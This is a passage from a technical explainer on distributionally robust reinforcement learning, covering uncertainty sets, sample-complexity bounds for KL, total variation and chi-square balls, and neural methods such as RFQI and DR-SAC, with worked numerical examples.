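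If the adversary used the full radius at every step, the expected log-likelihood ratio after 100 steps would be 10 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1 against the nominal model. An observer could usually tell from one run that the model was wrong. The robust operator still guards against this adversary at every later step, because its radius isn't updated on the evidence.

A single budget for the whole run gives a much milder worst case. Suppose each of 100 steps pays 1 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, without discounting, so the nominal total is 90. With a KL radius of 0.1 at every step, the worst-case total is 74.3. With a budget of 0.1 for the whole run, the adversary does best to spread it evenly, and the worst-case total is 88.6. For small budgets, the approximation given earlier puts the losses over N steps at

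- Nσ√(2δ) with a separate radius δ at each step
- σ√(2Nδ) with one budget δ for the whole run

where σ is the standard deviation of one step's reward. The separate radii cost √N times as much, or 10 times as much over 100 steps.

A shared budget needs its own calibration. Raising it to 10 nats to match the total would let the adversary use it all at one step. Breaking the machine at the first step takes 6.9 nats and leaves it worth 1, whereas with a radius of 0.1 at each step the machine is still worth about 21.

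Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, object to rectangular sets because of the same accumulation. They argue that these sets assume every parameter takes its worst value simultaneously, which rarely happens in practice. They instead limit the number of departures, as described earlier, and give a way to choose the limit. If each step's transitions depart from the nominal ones independently with probability 0.01, their bound implies that a 100-step run contains at most 4 departures with 95% probability, whereas an ordinary rectangular set allows for 100.

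The agent has to notice the departures, and Mannor and colleagues describe two situations in which it can. Sometimes an outside signal reveals the departure, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a market crash. In others, a departure produces outcomes that almost never occur under the nominal model, so seeing one nearly proves that a departure has happened. If nature instead fixes in advance which states depart and the agent can't observe that choice, finding the best policy is NP-hard even when each state's uncertainty set is a line segment.

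### Smaller sets with the same guarantee

A confidence region is larger than the guarantee requires, even at a single step. If the true model lies in the set, the floor holds for every policy and every value function, but the user needs it only for the policy in use and its own value function. In the earlier example of an action with 10 next states and 100 samples, a one-sided 95% bound on the average next-state value lies about 0.16σ below the estimate for one value function fixed in advance, where σ is now the standard deviation of that value. A ball of radius 0.085 subtracts about 0.41σ, or 2.5 times as much. A radius of about 0.0135 would be enough for this one value function.

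The value function isn't fixed in advance, since it depends on the set. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, handles this circularity by alternating between the two:

1. It starts from a prior distribution over transition models and draws samples from the posterior, which is the prior updated with the data.
2. For each value function on a list, and each state and action, it finds a lower bound on the average next-state value that holds with the required posterior probability.
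3. It builds the smallest L1 ball that reaches down to that bound for every value function on the list.
4. It solves the robust problem with these balls. If they don't protect the new value function, it adds that function to the list and repeats.

The proof of the lower bound uses only the one-step inequality for the policy's own value function, and the resulting balls can satisfy it without containing the true model. The algorithm may not terminate. If it doesn't, Petrik and Russell recommend using Bayesian confidence regions for the states and actions that still fail.

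One test of RSVF, at 95% confidence, used a single action with five possible next states, worth 1 to 5, and 200 simulated data sets. Each method computed a lower bound on the action's value, and a well-calibrated bound should fail, by exceeding the true value, about 5% of the time. The bounds from confidence regions never failed, while RSVF's failed at the intended 5% rate. On two full decision problems, RSVF gave tighter bounds than the other robust methods, but none of the bounds failed, so even RSVF was too cautious there. The one-step tests drew the true model from the same prior that the algorithm used, which favours Bayesian methods. With a misleading prior, the guarantee could fail.

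Part of the remaining caution comes from assuming that the worst errors occur in every state at once. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) apply the confidence level to the return itself. They choose the policy with the highest level y such that the return is at least y with, say, 95% probability over the unknown model. If a run has 50 stages, and the estimation errors in their contributions are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the 5th percentile of the total is about 11.6 below its mean. Adding up the 5th percentiles of the separate stages gives a total 82 below the mean. The percentile criterion accounts for errors cancelling across stages, but optimising it is NP-hard, according to *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), which uses robust MDPs to approximate it.

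Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, replace the single set with nested sets, each with its own confidence level. For example, the machine's owner might be at least 80% sure that the breakdown probability is below 0.002 and certain that it is below 0.0082. If nature redraws the probability at each step, only its average matters, and Grand-Clément shows that such problems reduce to an ordinary robust MDP over the possible averages. The worst average is about 0.0032, which makes the machine worth about 76. The owner therefore keeps the machine, but would have traded it if using the outer set alone.

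### Leaving out impossible transitions

A ball around a next-state distribution also contains distributions that no real change could produce. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, assume that each distribution is a mixture of known modes and put the ball around the mixing weights instead. Suppose that on a dry road, a delivery van ends in a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and one worth 5 with probability 0.1. On a wet road, those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, and the van crashes, which is worth 0, with probability 0.1. The road is wet 20% of the time, so the nominal value is 9.

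| Uncertainty set | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| Total variation ball of radius 0.1 around the weather probabilities | 8.75 |
| Smallest total variation ball around the next-state distribution that covers the same changes (radius 0.04) | 8.6 |
| Total variation ball of radius 0.1 around the next-state distribution | 8.0 |

Both balls around the next-state distribution let the adversary turn perfect deliveries directly into crashes, which no change in the weather could do.

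Factored sets also exclude unrealistic distributions, and Tang and colleagues recommend them as less conservative. They are less conservative only because they allow a smaller set of distributions at each state and action, so Grand-Clément suggests that it may be easier to work with rectangular sets directly.

Liu and Xu's saving depends on a complete list of modes. If a new mode appears, such as black ice, their set doesn't contain it. Their adversary still picks the weights separately for each state and action, so it can make the road wet for one action and dry for another on the same day.

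## How much data does a robust policy need?

The radius sets the size of the ball, but the learner usually has to estimate its centre, P0, from samples, and a poor estimate can lead to the wrong policy. The sample complexity is the number of samples a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best robust value from every starting state.

Most results assume a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action, known in the literature as a generative model. With S states and A actions, the learner draws N next states for each of the SA pairs, uses the observed frequencies as P0 and runs robust value iteration on the result. The benchmark is the ordinary MDP, which needs about

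SA/((1−γ)³ε²)

samples in total, as Chen and colleagues explain. This formula and the ones below leave out constants and logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, on a scale that runs to 100, the benchmark is a million samples for each state and action, and halving ε quadruples it.

The sample count grows with the cube of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), because of how errors add up. With N samples, the estimated average value of the next state is off by about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of that value, and these errors accumulate over the horizon. The variances along a run add up to the variance of the total reward, so σ can't be as large as 1/(1−γ) at every step. If it could, the count would grow with the fourth power of the horizon. If R is the gap between the values of the best and worst states, a lemma by Shi and colleagues implies that the learner needs about R/((1−γ)²ε²)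 samples per pair. In an ordinary MDP, R can be as large as 1/(1−γ), which gives the cube.

### Total variation balls need less data

For total variation, Shi and colleagues proved that robust value iteration needs about

SA/((1−γ)²ε²) × min( 1/(1−γ), 1/δ )

samples when ε is small enough, and that no method can do better over almost the whole range of δ. The count never exceeds the benchmark. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.5, the minimum is 2 instead of 100, so the robust problem needs 50 times less data.

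The saving arises because worst-case values vary less from state to state. From any state, the adversary can send a share δ of the probability to the worst state. The highest value V_max and the lowest value V_min therefore satisfy

V_max ≤ 1 + γ[ (1−δ)V_max + δV_min ]

and it follows that R is at most 1/(1 − γ(1−δ)). For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.5, that is about 2, compared with 100 in the ordinary problem. A learner has less to get wrong when all the states are worth nearly the same.

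Contamination sets give the same count by a different argument. As shown earlier, guarding against contamination β is the same as solving the nominal problem with discount factor γ(1−β). The benchmark for that shorter horizon, adjusted for the error in V_min, is SA/((1−γ)²(1−γ(1−β))ε²). This is lower than the upper bound SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²) that Wang and colleagues list for contamination sets.

Needing fewer samples does not mean that a robust policy will perform better than an ordinary policy trained on the same data. The error ε is a shortfall in robust value, so the sample counts for different balls are for reaching different targets. In a model with a state worth 0, every robust value at δ = 0.5 is below 2. An error of 1 is then 1% of the largest nominal value but more than half of the largest robust one. At δ = 1, as Lu and colleagues point out, the learner needs no samples, because the ball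 contains every distribution wherever its centre is. The resulting policy is optimal for that ball but may be very poor in the real environment. More data doesn't remove the performance lost to caution, because that loss would remain even if P0 were known exactly.

### Chi-square balls can need more

For chi-square, the upper and lower bounds are the benchmark multiplied by

1 + max(√δ, δ)/(1−γ) and 1 + δ/(1−γ)

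respectively. Chen and colleagues present these bounds, which improve on those in the 2024 revision of Shi and colleagues' paper. The older upper bound exceeded the benchmark by a factor of 1/(1−γ) even for tiny balls. The new ones agree with each other when δ is below about (1−γ)² or above about 1, and differ by at most a factor of 1/√(1−γ) in between. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, a learner needs about 100 times as many samples as for an ordinary MDP.

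Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast with total variation to the shape of the chi-square ball, which depends on P0 much more than the shape of a total variation ball does. The robust update can therefore amplify an error in P0. Suppose an unlucky sample puts the machine's breakdown probability at 0.002 instead of 0.001. With a total variation radius of 0.01, the worst-case probability also rises by 0.001, from 0.011 to 0.012. With a chi-square radius of 0.02, it rises from 0.0055 to 0.0083, nearly three times the original error.

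### KL balls and rare events

KL balls magnify errors in the same way. In this example, with a KL radius of 0.01, the worst-case breakdown probability rises from 0.0082 to 0.0111. KL balls also exclude any event missing from the sample, and if a breakdown has probability 0.001, a learner needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The bounds therefore depend on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model.

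The first bounds for KL were far too large to be useful. Shi and Chi list two, by Zhou and colleagues and by Panaganti and Kalathil, that grow exponentially with 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a factor of e^(1/(1−γ)) is about 10⁴³. Later proofs replaced the exponential with 1/p_min² and then with 1/p_min, and the best upper bound before Wang and colleagues' paper was SA/(p_min(1−γ)⁴ε²). In November 2026, Wang and colleagues proved that for δ up to 1, robust value iteration needs at most the benchmark multiplied by

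min{ e^(2δ/p_min), 1 + 2√δ/p_min, 2/p_min } + √δ/(1−γ)

For δ between 1 and log(1/p_min), the multiplier is 1/p_min + e^δ/(1−γ). Their lower bound, for δ between 1−γ and log(1/p_min), is the benchmark multiplied by

max{ 1, δe^δ/(1−γ), δ²(1−γ)/p_min }

where the last term requires p_min to be at most 1/8. For smaller radii, they use an earlier result that no method can beat the benchmark.

The table gives the multiples of the benchmark for γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.001. Where there are two numbers, they are the lower and upper bounds. Radii aren't comparable across divergences, so the table is best read down each column.

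| Radius δ | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 to 11 | 1 to 210 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 to 33 | 11 to 660 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 51 to 72 | 82 to 1,500 |

The previous best upper bound for KL would be 100,000 in every row.

KL robustness needs no extra data when the radius δ is below both (1−γ)² and p_min. For the machine, the limit is a radius of 0.0001, which covers breakdown probabilities only up to about 0.0015. The radius of 0.01 used in earlier examples is far above that limit.

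In the worst-path case described earlier, where δ is at least log(1/p_min), only the list of possible next states matters. About SA/p_min samples are then necessary and sufficient, regardless of ε and γ. With p_min = 0.001, that is about 1,000 samples per state and action. For smaller δ, the exact probabilities still matter, and the lower bound grows with δ until δ reaches the threshold, where the number of samples needed drops.

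When p_min is at least 1−γ, Wang and colleagues' bounds differ by at most a factor of 1/√(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.99. The gap is wider for rarer events. The paper's introduction limits it to the larger of 1/(1−γ) and (1−γ)/p_min, but the theorems leave a gap of √(1−γ)/p_min at δ = 1−γ. For γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.0001, the gap from the theorems is a factor of 1,000, while the introduction's formula gives 100. Nobody yet knows how much data KL robustness takes in this range.

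### Learning from records

In offline learning, the learner has no simulator, only records of someone else's decisions, so the amount of data it needs depends on which states and actions those records cover. The simplest assumption is that every state-action pair makes up at least a share μ_min of the records. Shi and colleagues show that their simulator bounds then still apply, with 1/μ_min in place of SA. For a problem with 500 pairs, 1/μ_min is 500 if the records are spread evenly, but 100,000 if the rarest pair accounts for one record in 100,000.

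Shi and Chi's result for KL balls requires less coverage. The records must cover only the state-action pairs that the best robust policy would visit under some model in the ball. For each of these pairs, Shi and Chi divide how often the policy visits it, capped at 1/S, by how often it appears in the records. The coverage coefficient C is the largest of these ratios. C is at most A if the records are spread evenly over all pairs, and it is infinite if they lack a pair that the policy visits.

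The models in the ball make this condition stricter than its counterpart in ordinary offline learning. Suppose the recorded drivers skidded once in 10,000 journeys, but under the worst model the best robust policy would skid once in 100. The records may then contain enough data to plan ordinary journeys but too few skids to learn how to recover from one.

Their algorithm lowers the estimated value of actions with little data, as R2PVI does, and needs about

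SC/( P(1−γ)⁴δ²ε² )

samples, where P is the smallest positive transition probability that the best robust policy meets under the nominal model. When δ is below about 1−γ, their lower bound is SC/((1−γ)³ε²). The upper bound grows without limit as δ shrinks to zero, although the problem then turns into an ordinary one, so the factor 1/δ² probably comes from the method of proof and not from the problem itself.

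### Learning by trial and error

An online learner acts in the training environment, without a simulator or existing records. It starts each run from a given state and can only collect data in the states it reaches. Theorists measure its progress by regret, the total shortfall in robust value over all its runs.

With total variation, the adversary can send the agent to a state that training never reaches, as in Lu and colleagues' example of the good and bad states, described earlier. They prove that in such problems every learning method has regret of at least the order of δHK after K runs of H steps, so the average shortfall per run stays at least on the order of δH however long the agent trains. With a simulator, the same problems are easy, because the learner can query the bad state directly.

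They avoid this by assuming that the best robust value is zero in some state. A special case is a fail state, which pays nothing and leads only to other fail states, like the broken machine. The total variation adversary always moves probability to the worst state, and the agent needs no data about a state whose value it already knows to be zero. What remains of the worst case involves only next states that the nominal model allows. Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm needs about

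min(H, 1/δ) × H²SA/ε²

samples, compared with H³SA/ε² for an ordinary problem. With H = 100 and δ = 0.5, that is again 50 times less.

A fail state doesn't help in the same way with KL or chi-square, because the divergence added by moving probability to it depends on how likely it already is. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead assume a bound on the "supremal visitation ratio", which measures how many times more often the agent may visit a state under a model in the ball than in training. Their algorithm adds a bonus to rarely tried actions to encourage exploration, and its average shortfall shrinks if the ratio is bounded. They also prove that any such guarantee must depend on the ratio, and that learning can become exponentially hard without a limit on it.

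The ratio can be very large even when no single transition is rare. Suppose an agent reaches a state only after ten bad outcomes in a row, each with nominal probability 0.1. In training, this happens on average once in ten billion runs. With a KL radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise each probability to 0.257, which makes the state about 12,600 times as likely. With a radius of about 2.30, it can make the state certain, so the agent would need to know how to act in a state it has almost no chance of seeing in training. The ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps in the chain.

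*ORVIT* (2025) argues that both conditions can be infeasible in practice because a learner cannot know beforehand that they hold, and it offers guarantees for general f-divergences without them. But if He and colleagues are right that some problems with a large ratio are exponentially hard, any guarantee that covers those problems must be weak for them. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, still consider it essential that the worst-case model allow only next states that the nominal model allows. An earlier paper by Dong and colleagues reported that average regret shrinks for total variation when the nominal model gives every next state positive probability, but Lu and colleagues and He and colleagues both found errors in its proofs.

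### Long-run average reward

The discounted bounds that depend on ε grow without limit as γ approaches 1. For tasks that run indefinitely, theorists often drop discounting and consider the average reward per step, g. The robust Bellman equation then becomes

u(s) + g = max over a of [ r(s,a) + inf { Σ P(s') u(s') : P in U(s,a) } ]

where the bias u(s) measures how much total reward the agent gains or loses by starting in s. The gap between the highest and lowest bias, called the span, replaces R as the measure of how much an error can cost.

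Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, compare the results of 2025 and 2026, which differ mainly in what they assume about movement between states. For KL balls, Zijun Chen, Shengbo Wang and Nian Si (2025) assumed that the process forgets its starting state at a guaranteed rate under every policy. For total variation, Yang and colleagues (2026) assumed only that every policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states, and their count is

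SA( span + δ × span² )/ε²

where ε is now an error in reward per step. Lu, Chen and Si prove that the span is at most 1/δ for total variation, which makes this count at most 2SA/(δε²). The discounted result agrees. An error of ε per step corresponds to ε/(1−γ) in the discounted total, and putting that into Shi and colleagues' formula, for δ above 1−γ, gives SA/(δε²) with no horizon in it.

Lu, Chen and Si themselves require only weak communication, which means that the agent can travel between any two states that matter in the long run under some policy. Their method solves a discounted problem with a discount factor that moves towards 1 as the data grow. It needs about

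SA × span²/(p_min²ε²)

samples to find a good policy, and p_min times as many to estimate the best average reward. For total variation and Wasserstein balls, any positive radius is enough, and the nominal model doesn't even have to be weakly communicating, because the adversary can connect the states. For KL balls with a separate radius for each state and action, the nominal model must be weakly communicating and the radius must be below log(1/(1−p_min)), or about 0.001 when p_min is 0.001. A larger radius could let the adversary remove a transition altogether and cut off part of the model.

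The span can be extremely large under KL. Lu, Chen and Si construct problems where the span is at least (p_min^−(S−1) − 1)/(1 − p_min), which is about a billion with 10 states and p_min = 0.1. This holds for every sufficiently small radius, so the difficulty comes from a nominal model in which some states are very hard to reach, not from the adversary.

They also tested their method on a problem with three states, using between 10 and 100,000 samples per state-action pair. For all four uncertainty sets tested, the error in the estimated average reward fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per pair. A problem with 20 states and 30 actions gave the same rate. These tests measured how accurately the method estimated the best average reward, which in theory needs less data than finding a policy that achieves it.

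## How are robust operators trained with neural networks?

The sample counts above assume a table with one entry for each state and action. A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so no table can list its states, and a neural network has to estimate Q instead. Fitted Q-iteration is a common way to train one. It starts from recorded transitions, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s'. For each transition, the algorithm computes the target r + γV(s') from the current network. It then fits a new network to the targets by least squares, and repeats.

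Each target uses only one sampled next state, so it can be far off. Least squares fits the average of the targets, which is enough for the ordinary Bellman operator because it uses the average of V(s'). The KL operator uses a different quantity, and fitting one-sample targets gives the wrong answer for it however many transitions there are.

### The bias from a single sample

A KL ball around a single observed next state s' contains no other distribution, so the robust target is V(s'), the same as the ordinary target. In the two-action example, the single-sample targets for action A are 10 or 0 and average 9, but A's robust value at a radius of 0.1 is 7.43. An agent trained on these targets learns the nominal value and prefers A to the safe action B, which is worth 8.

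Using more samples per target reduces the error. The estimates for A average about 8.60 with two samples and 7.86 with ten. The worst-case value is a convex function of P0, so noise in the estimate of P0 makes these estimates too high on average. This bias removes some of the protection that the ball should provide.

Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* that existing methods typically need at least on the order of 1/ε samples per update to reach an accuracy of ε. Drawing this many samples amounts to estimating the transition probabilities, which model-free learning is supposed to avoid. With recorded data and continuous states, extra samples aren't available because the same state and action almost never occur twice. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem.

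### Multilevel Monte Carlo

If a simulator is available, a randomised calculation can remove the bias. Zijian Liu and colleagues introduced this approach to robust Q-learning in 2022. Each update of a table entry works as follows:

1. Draw one next state and compute the robust value from it alone.
2. Pick a level n = 0, 1, 2, … at random, with a probability p_n that falls by a constant factor from one level to the next.
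3. Draw next states until there are 2^(n+1). Compute the robust value from all of them and from each half separately. The correction is the value from the whole sample minus the average of the values from the two halves.
4. Add the correction, divided by p_n, to the value from step 1.

Dividing by p_n makes each level's correction count in full on average. The level 0 correction then replaces the average one-sample estimate with the average two-sample estimate, level 1 goes from two samples to four, and so on without end. For action A, the level 0 correction averages 8.60 − 9 = −0.40. All the corrections together average −1.57, which brings the average estimate from 9 to 7.43.

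The number of samples doubles with each level, so the expected number is finite only if each p_n is less than half the one before. But if p_n falls too fast, the rare corrections at high levels become very large when divided by p_n. Corrections typically halve from one level to the next, so their variance stays finite if each p_n is more than a quarter of the one before. Liu and colleagues' version needed infinitely many samples per update in expectation. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* made the expected number constant. For example, if each p_n is three-eighths of the one before, an update takes five samples on average.

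A later version in *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) limits the number of levels for KL and chi-square balls, which leaves a small, controllable bias.

All of these methods must be able to sample repeatedly from the same state and action. Dam and colleagues also object that multilevel Monte Carlo needs random sampling for every state-action pair in each iteration. Their planner avoids this by searching a tree of possible futures from the current state.

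### Running averages on different time scales

An algorithm can also combine samples from different updates. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2023) do this in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* to learn from one continuous run, without a simulator that can return to earlier states. Their algorithm, DRQ, keeps running estimates of the nominal averages in the dual, the dual variable and the Q-values. It updates the averages fastest and the Q-values slowest, so the averages and the dual variable have nearly adjusted to the current Q-values before those change much. Liang and colleagues proved that DRQ converges but, as Wang and Zhang point out, did not establish how fast.

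Wang and Zhang's own algorithm, Mean-Variance Stochastic Approximation (MVSA), has a convergence rate but solves a slightly different problem. It replaces the worst case with the small-ball approximation derived earlier, m − √(2δσ²), where m and σ² are the mean and variance of the next-state value. The standard deviation isn't linear in P0, so a single sample can't give an unbiased estimate of it. The mean and the mean square are linear in P0, so MVSA estimates both with fast updates, computes σ from them, and updates the Q-values slowly.

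They proved a central limit theorem for the algorithm. After n updates, the error is approximately normal, with a known covariance, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem requires a unique best action in every state and does not apply to DRQ. The error is measured from the solution of the approximate problem. That solution differs from the true robust Q-function by up to γδ/(1−γ) times the spread of its values, and more data does not reduce this difference.

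The proof also requires γ(1 + √(2δ)) to be below 1, which limits δ to about 0.006 when γ = 0.9 and to about 0.00005 when γ = 0.99. This condition seems stricter than necessary, since the error still fell at almost exactly the predicted rate in a stock-control problem that slightly violates it (γ = 0.7, δ = 0.1). The theoretical 95% region contained 92.8% of 1,000 runs. Each update in these tests drew one next state for every state and action from a simulator, and the theorem doesn't yet cover learning from a single trajectory.

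### Making the target linear

The logarithm in the KL dual causes the bias, and it appeared only when we eliminated η. The general dual with both variables is, for KL,

η − λδ − λ E_P0[ exp( (η − V)/λ − 1 ) ]

For fixed λ and η, the dual objective is an average under P0, so one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of it. For action A, the best values are λ ≈ 8.81 and η ≈ 17.1. At these values, a sampled good outcome gives 8.97 and a bad one gives −6.39, which average to 7.43 under P0.

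That leaves λ and η to find. One sample also gives an unbiased estimate of the slope of the dual, so an algorithm can improve both with small gradient steps. But the gradients grow without limit as λ approaches zero, so Yang and colleagues fix λ and use a penalty instead of a ball. With a simulator, their algorithm takes many gradient steps on η for each state and action before every update of the Q-table. When learning from a single run, it updates η and the Q-table once each, for the state and action just visited.

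Both versions store only a Q-value and an η for each state and action, instead of a full table of transition probabilities. But the simulator version's sample bound grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of the usual 1/ε², so halving the error multiplies the bound by 16 instead of four.

For a KL penalty, Zhang and colleagues avoid the search for η as well. Their method, robust fitted-Z iteration (RFZI), learns the average inside the logarithm,

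Z(s,a) = E_P0[ exp(−V(s')/λ) ]

and recovers the Q-value afterwards as r − γλ log Z. The next state's value V(s') is the largest r(s',a') − γλ log Z(s',a') over actions a', so the Z-function has its own Bellman equation:

Z(s,a) = E_P0[ exp( −max over a' of ( r(s',a') − γλ log Z(s',a') ) / λ ) ]

The logarithm is now inside the average, so it no longer biases estimates made from sampled next states. The algorithm computes the exponential for each recorded next state and fits a new network for Z to the results by least squares. For action A with λ = 8.81, the targets are 0.321 for the good outcome and 1 for the bad one. Their average is 0.389, and −8.81 × log(0.389) gives the penalised value of 8.31 found earlier.

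Taking the logarithm at the end can magnify errors, because Z can be as small as e^(−1/(λ(1−γ))), and a small error in a number that close to zero becomes a large error in its logarithm. The error bound for RFZI therefore includes the factor e^(1/(λ(1−γ))), and the data requirement grows with the square of that factor. With γ = 0.99, the factor is about 47 for λ = 26 and almost 500 million for λ = 5. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the factor is unavoidable, though they cite related results suggesting that it is. They recommend a λ of about 1/(1−γ), which makes the factor about 2.7 but gives fairly mild protection. They also expect the method to suit problems with few actions, since each target needs a maximum over all of them.

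### A network for the dual variable

Yang and colleagues' method stores a separate dual variable η for each state and action, which is impossible when the states are continuous. Panaganti, Xu, Kalathil and Ghavamzadeh solved this for total variation balls in 2022 with robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), in which a second network, g(s,a), predicts η.

If the model has a fail state worth 0, the total variation dual is the highest value of E_P0[min(V, η)] − δη. It is linear in P0 for a fixed η, so RFQI can use one recorded next state per target. It alternates between two steps:

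1. Train g to maximise the average of min(V(s'), g(s,a)) − δg(s,a) over the recorded transitions.
2. Fit a new Q-network to the targets r + γ[ min(V(s'), g(s,a)) − δg(s,a) ].

Because the uncertainty set is rectangular, the best η for one state and action doesn't depend on the η for any other. A single network g can therefore replace all the separate searches. If g is flexible enough, maximising the average over the data also finds the best η for every state-action pair in the data. If it isn't, the learned g gives a value that is too low, since every η gives a lower bound on the robust value.

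The first step is a form of quantile regression. For a radius of 0.25, for example, g(s,a) learns the 75th percentile of the next state's value, and the adversary removes all the probability above that point.

Panaganti and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to penalties based on a wide class of f-divergences. In their algorithm, robust φ-regularised fitted Q-iteration (RPQ), g predicts the η in the penalised dual, and the target is

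r + γ[ g(s,a) − λ f*( (g(s,a) − V(s'))/λ ) ]

This is linear in P0 for KL too, so RPQ needs neither a simulator nor a special transform. Its error bound is the sum of a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of transitions, and terms that depend on how well the two networks can represent the required functions. But the data must cover every state and action that any policy could reach under any model within a divergence of 1/(λ(1−γ)) at each step. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 26, that divergence is almost 4, so few datasets would meet this condition.

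A second algorithm from the same paper, HyTQ, relaxes this requirement by mixing recorded data with new experience. It uses a total variation penalty and episodes of fixed length H. In each round, it runs its current policy for one episode in the training environment and adds the transitions to the recorded data. It then works backwards from the last step, fitting g and then Q to the combined data. The recorded data has to cover only what the best robust policy would visit in the training environment, because the new episodes cover what the learner's own policies visit. The guarantee still assumes a fail state.

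HyTQ may not need its second network, which learns g. HyTQ's targets are r + min(V(s'), g(s,a)), with g between 0 and λ, so they are highest when g = λ everywhere. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' closed form for the total variation penalty, which caps V(s') at V_min + λ, because a fail state makes V_min zero.

### Distributionally robust soft actor-critic

The fitted methods above pick the action with the highest Q-value, which is difficult when actions are continuous, like the force on a robot's joint. Actor-critic methods train a separate policy network, the actor, alongside the Q-network, the critic. For a robust actor, Zhang and colleagues derived the gradient of the robust value with respect to the policy, but this gradient is an average over runs in the worst-case model, where nobody can collect samples.

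*DR-SAC* (distributionally robust soft actor-critic) avoids this by changing only the critic. It shares its name with an earlier method by Smirnova and colleagues that solves a different problem. DR-SAC starts from SAC, adds a KL ball around the transitions, and learns only from recorded data. Its soft robust operator is the dual form of the KL operator given earlier, except that V(s) is now the average of Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) over the policy's actions, which includes the entropy bonus. After evaluating the policy with this operator, the algorithm moves the policy towards probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), as SAC does. With finitely many states and actions, alternating the two steps converges to the best robust policy. As with SAC, the convergence proof does not extend to the neural-network version.

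A network g(s,a) predicts the best λ for each state and action, for the same reason as in RFQI. But this dual keeps the logarithm, so g alone doesn't remove the bias from using a single next state. The algorithm therefore also trains a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model of the transitions that learns to turn a state, an action and random numbers into a plausible next state. The VAE can generate as many next states as needed for any recorded state and action.

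Each training step goes as follows:

1. Update the VAE on a batch of recorded transitions.
2. Generate m next states for each state and action in the batch.
3. Take a few gradient steps on g to maximise the average of −g log( mean of exp(−V(s')/g) ) − gδ, where the mean is over the m generated states.
4. Update a value network V towards the average of Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s), using the lowest estimate from several Q-networks to avoid overrating actions.
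5. Update each Q-network towards r plus γ times the dual value from step 3.
6. Update the policy to increase Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) at the recorded states.
7. Adjust τ to keep the policy's entropy near a chosen level.
8. Move slowly changing copies of the V- and Q-networks, which supply the targets, a little towards the current ones.

Many versions of SAC leave out the value network in step 4. The researchers kept it because training on Pendulum, a task of swinging up and balancing a pole, became unstable without it when a different algorithm had collected the data.

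The paper describes the VAE as resolving the double-sampling problem. The VAE does this by learning a simulator, but two errors remain. With a finite m, the estimate is still too high on average, as in the ten-sample example above. The KL ball is also centered on the VAE's distribution instead of P0, so if the VAE never generates a rare accident that appears once in the data, the ball offers no protection against it.

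### Training time

The researchers timed four methods on the same hardware, with one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart. In LunarLander, it lands a spacecraft, and in Reacher, it moves a two-jointed arm to a target. FQI is fitted Q-iteration without robustness. Times are in minutes.

| Method | Cartpole | LunarLander | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (not robust) | 2 | 16 | 13 |
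| DR-SAC | 4 | 36 | 32 |
| FQI (not robust) | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| RFQI | 93 | 238 | 159 |

Adding robustness made SAC take about 2 to 2.5 times as long, and FQI 11 to 14 times as long. Most of RFQI's extra time goes into training g, which takes 1,000 gradient steps per update by default, compared with five in DR-SAC. With five steps, RFQI finished LunarLander in 12 minutes, but its policy did much worse even in the unchanged environment.

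The researchers attribute this to the shape of RFQI's loss function, and the quantile regression in the total variation dual supports that explanation. For each transition, the slope of the loss is either δ or −(1−δ) and doesn't shrink as g approaches the right answer, so gradient steps tend to overshoot. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence, because the two methods also build on different algorithms.

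Replacing the separate searches for λ with one network saves a lot of time in these experiments. On Pendulum, SAC took 1.7 minutes and DR-SAC 4.7 minutes for 10,000 training steps. A version that solved for λ separately for each state and action took 260 minutes for 8,000 steps, and its policies were about as robust as DR-SAC's. That version called a general-purpose solver for each pair, so bisection on λ, run in parallel for a whole batch, would probably remove much of the time difference.

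The choice of generative model also affects training time and stability. A diffusion model, which generates each sample by removing noise in many small steps, gave similar robustness on Pendulum but took at least 4.5 times as long to train as the VAE. Normalizing flows, another type of generative model, were unstable even in the unchanged environment.

The times in the table are for one radius. The researchers chose the radius for each task by trying several values. They tried ten on Pendulum, which would take about 47 minutes at 4.7 minutes per run. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that keeping the radius fixed throughout training is a weakness of the deep methods, because it can make training unstable or the policy too cautious. It proposes adapting the radius during training.

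## Do robust policies hold up in experiments?

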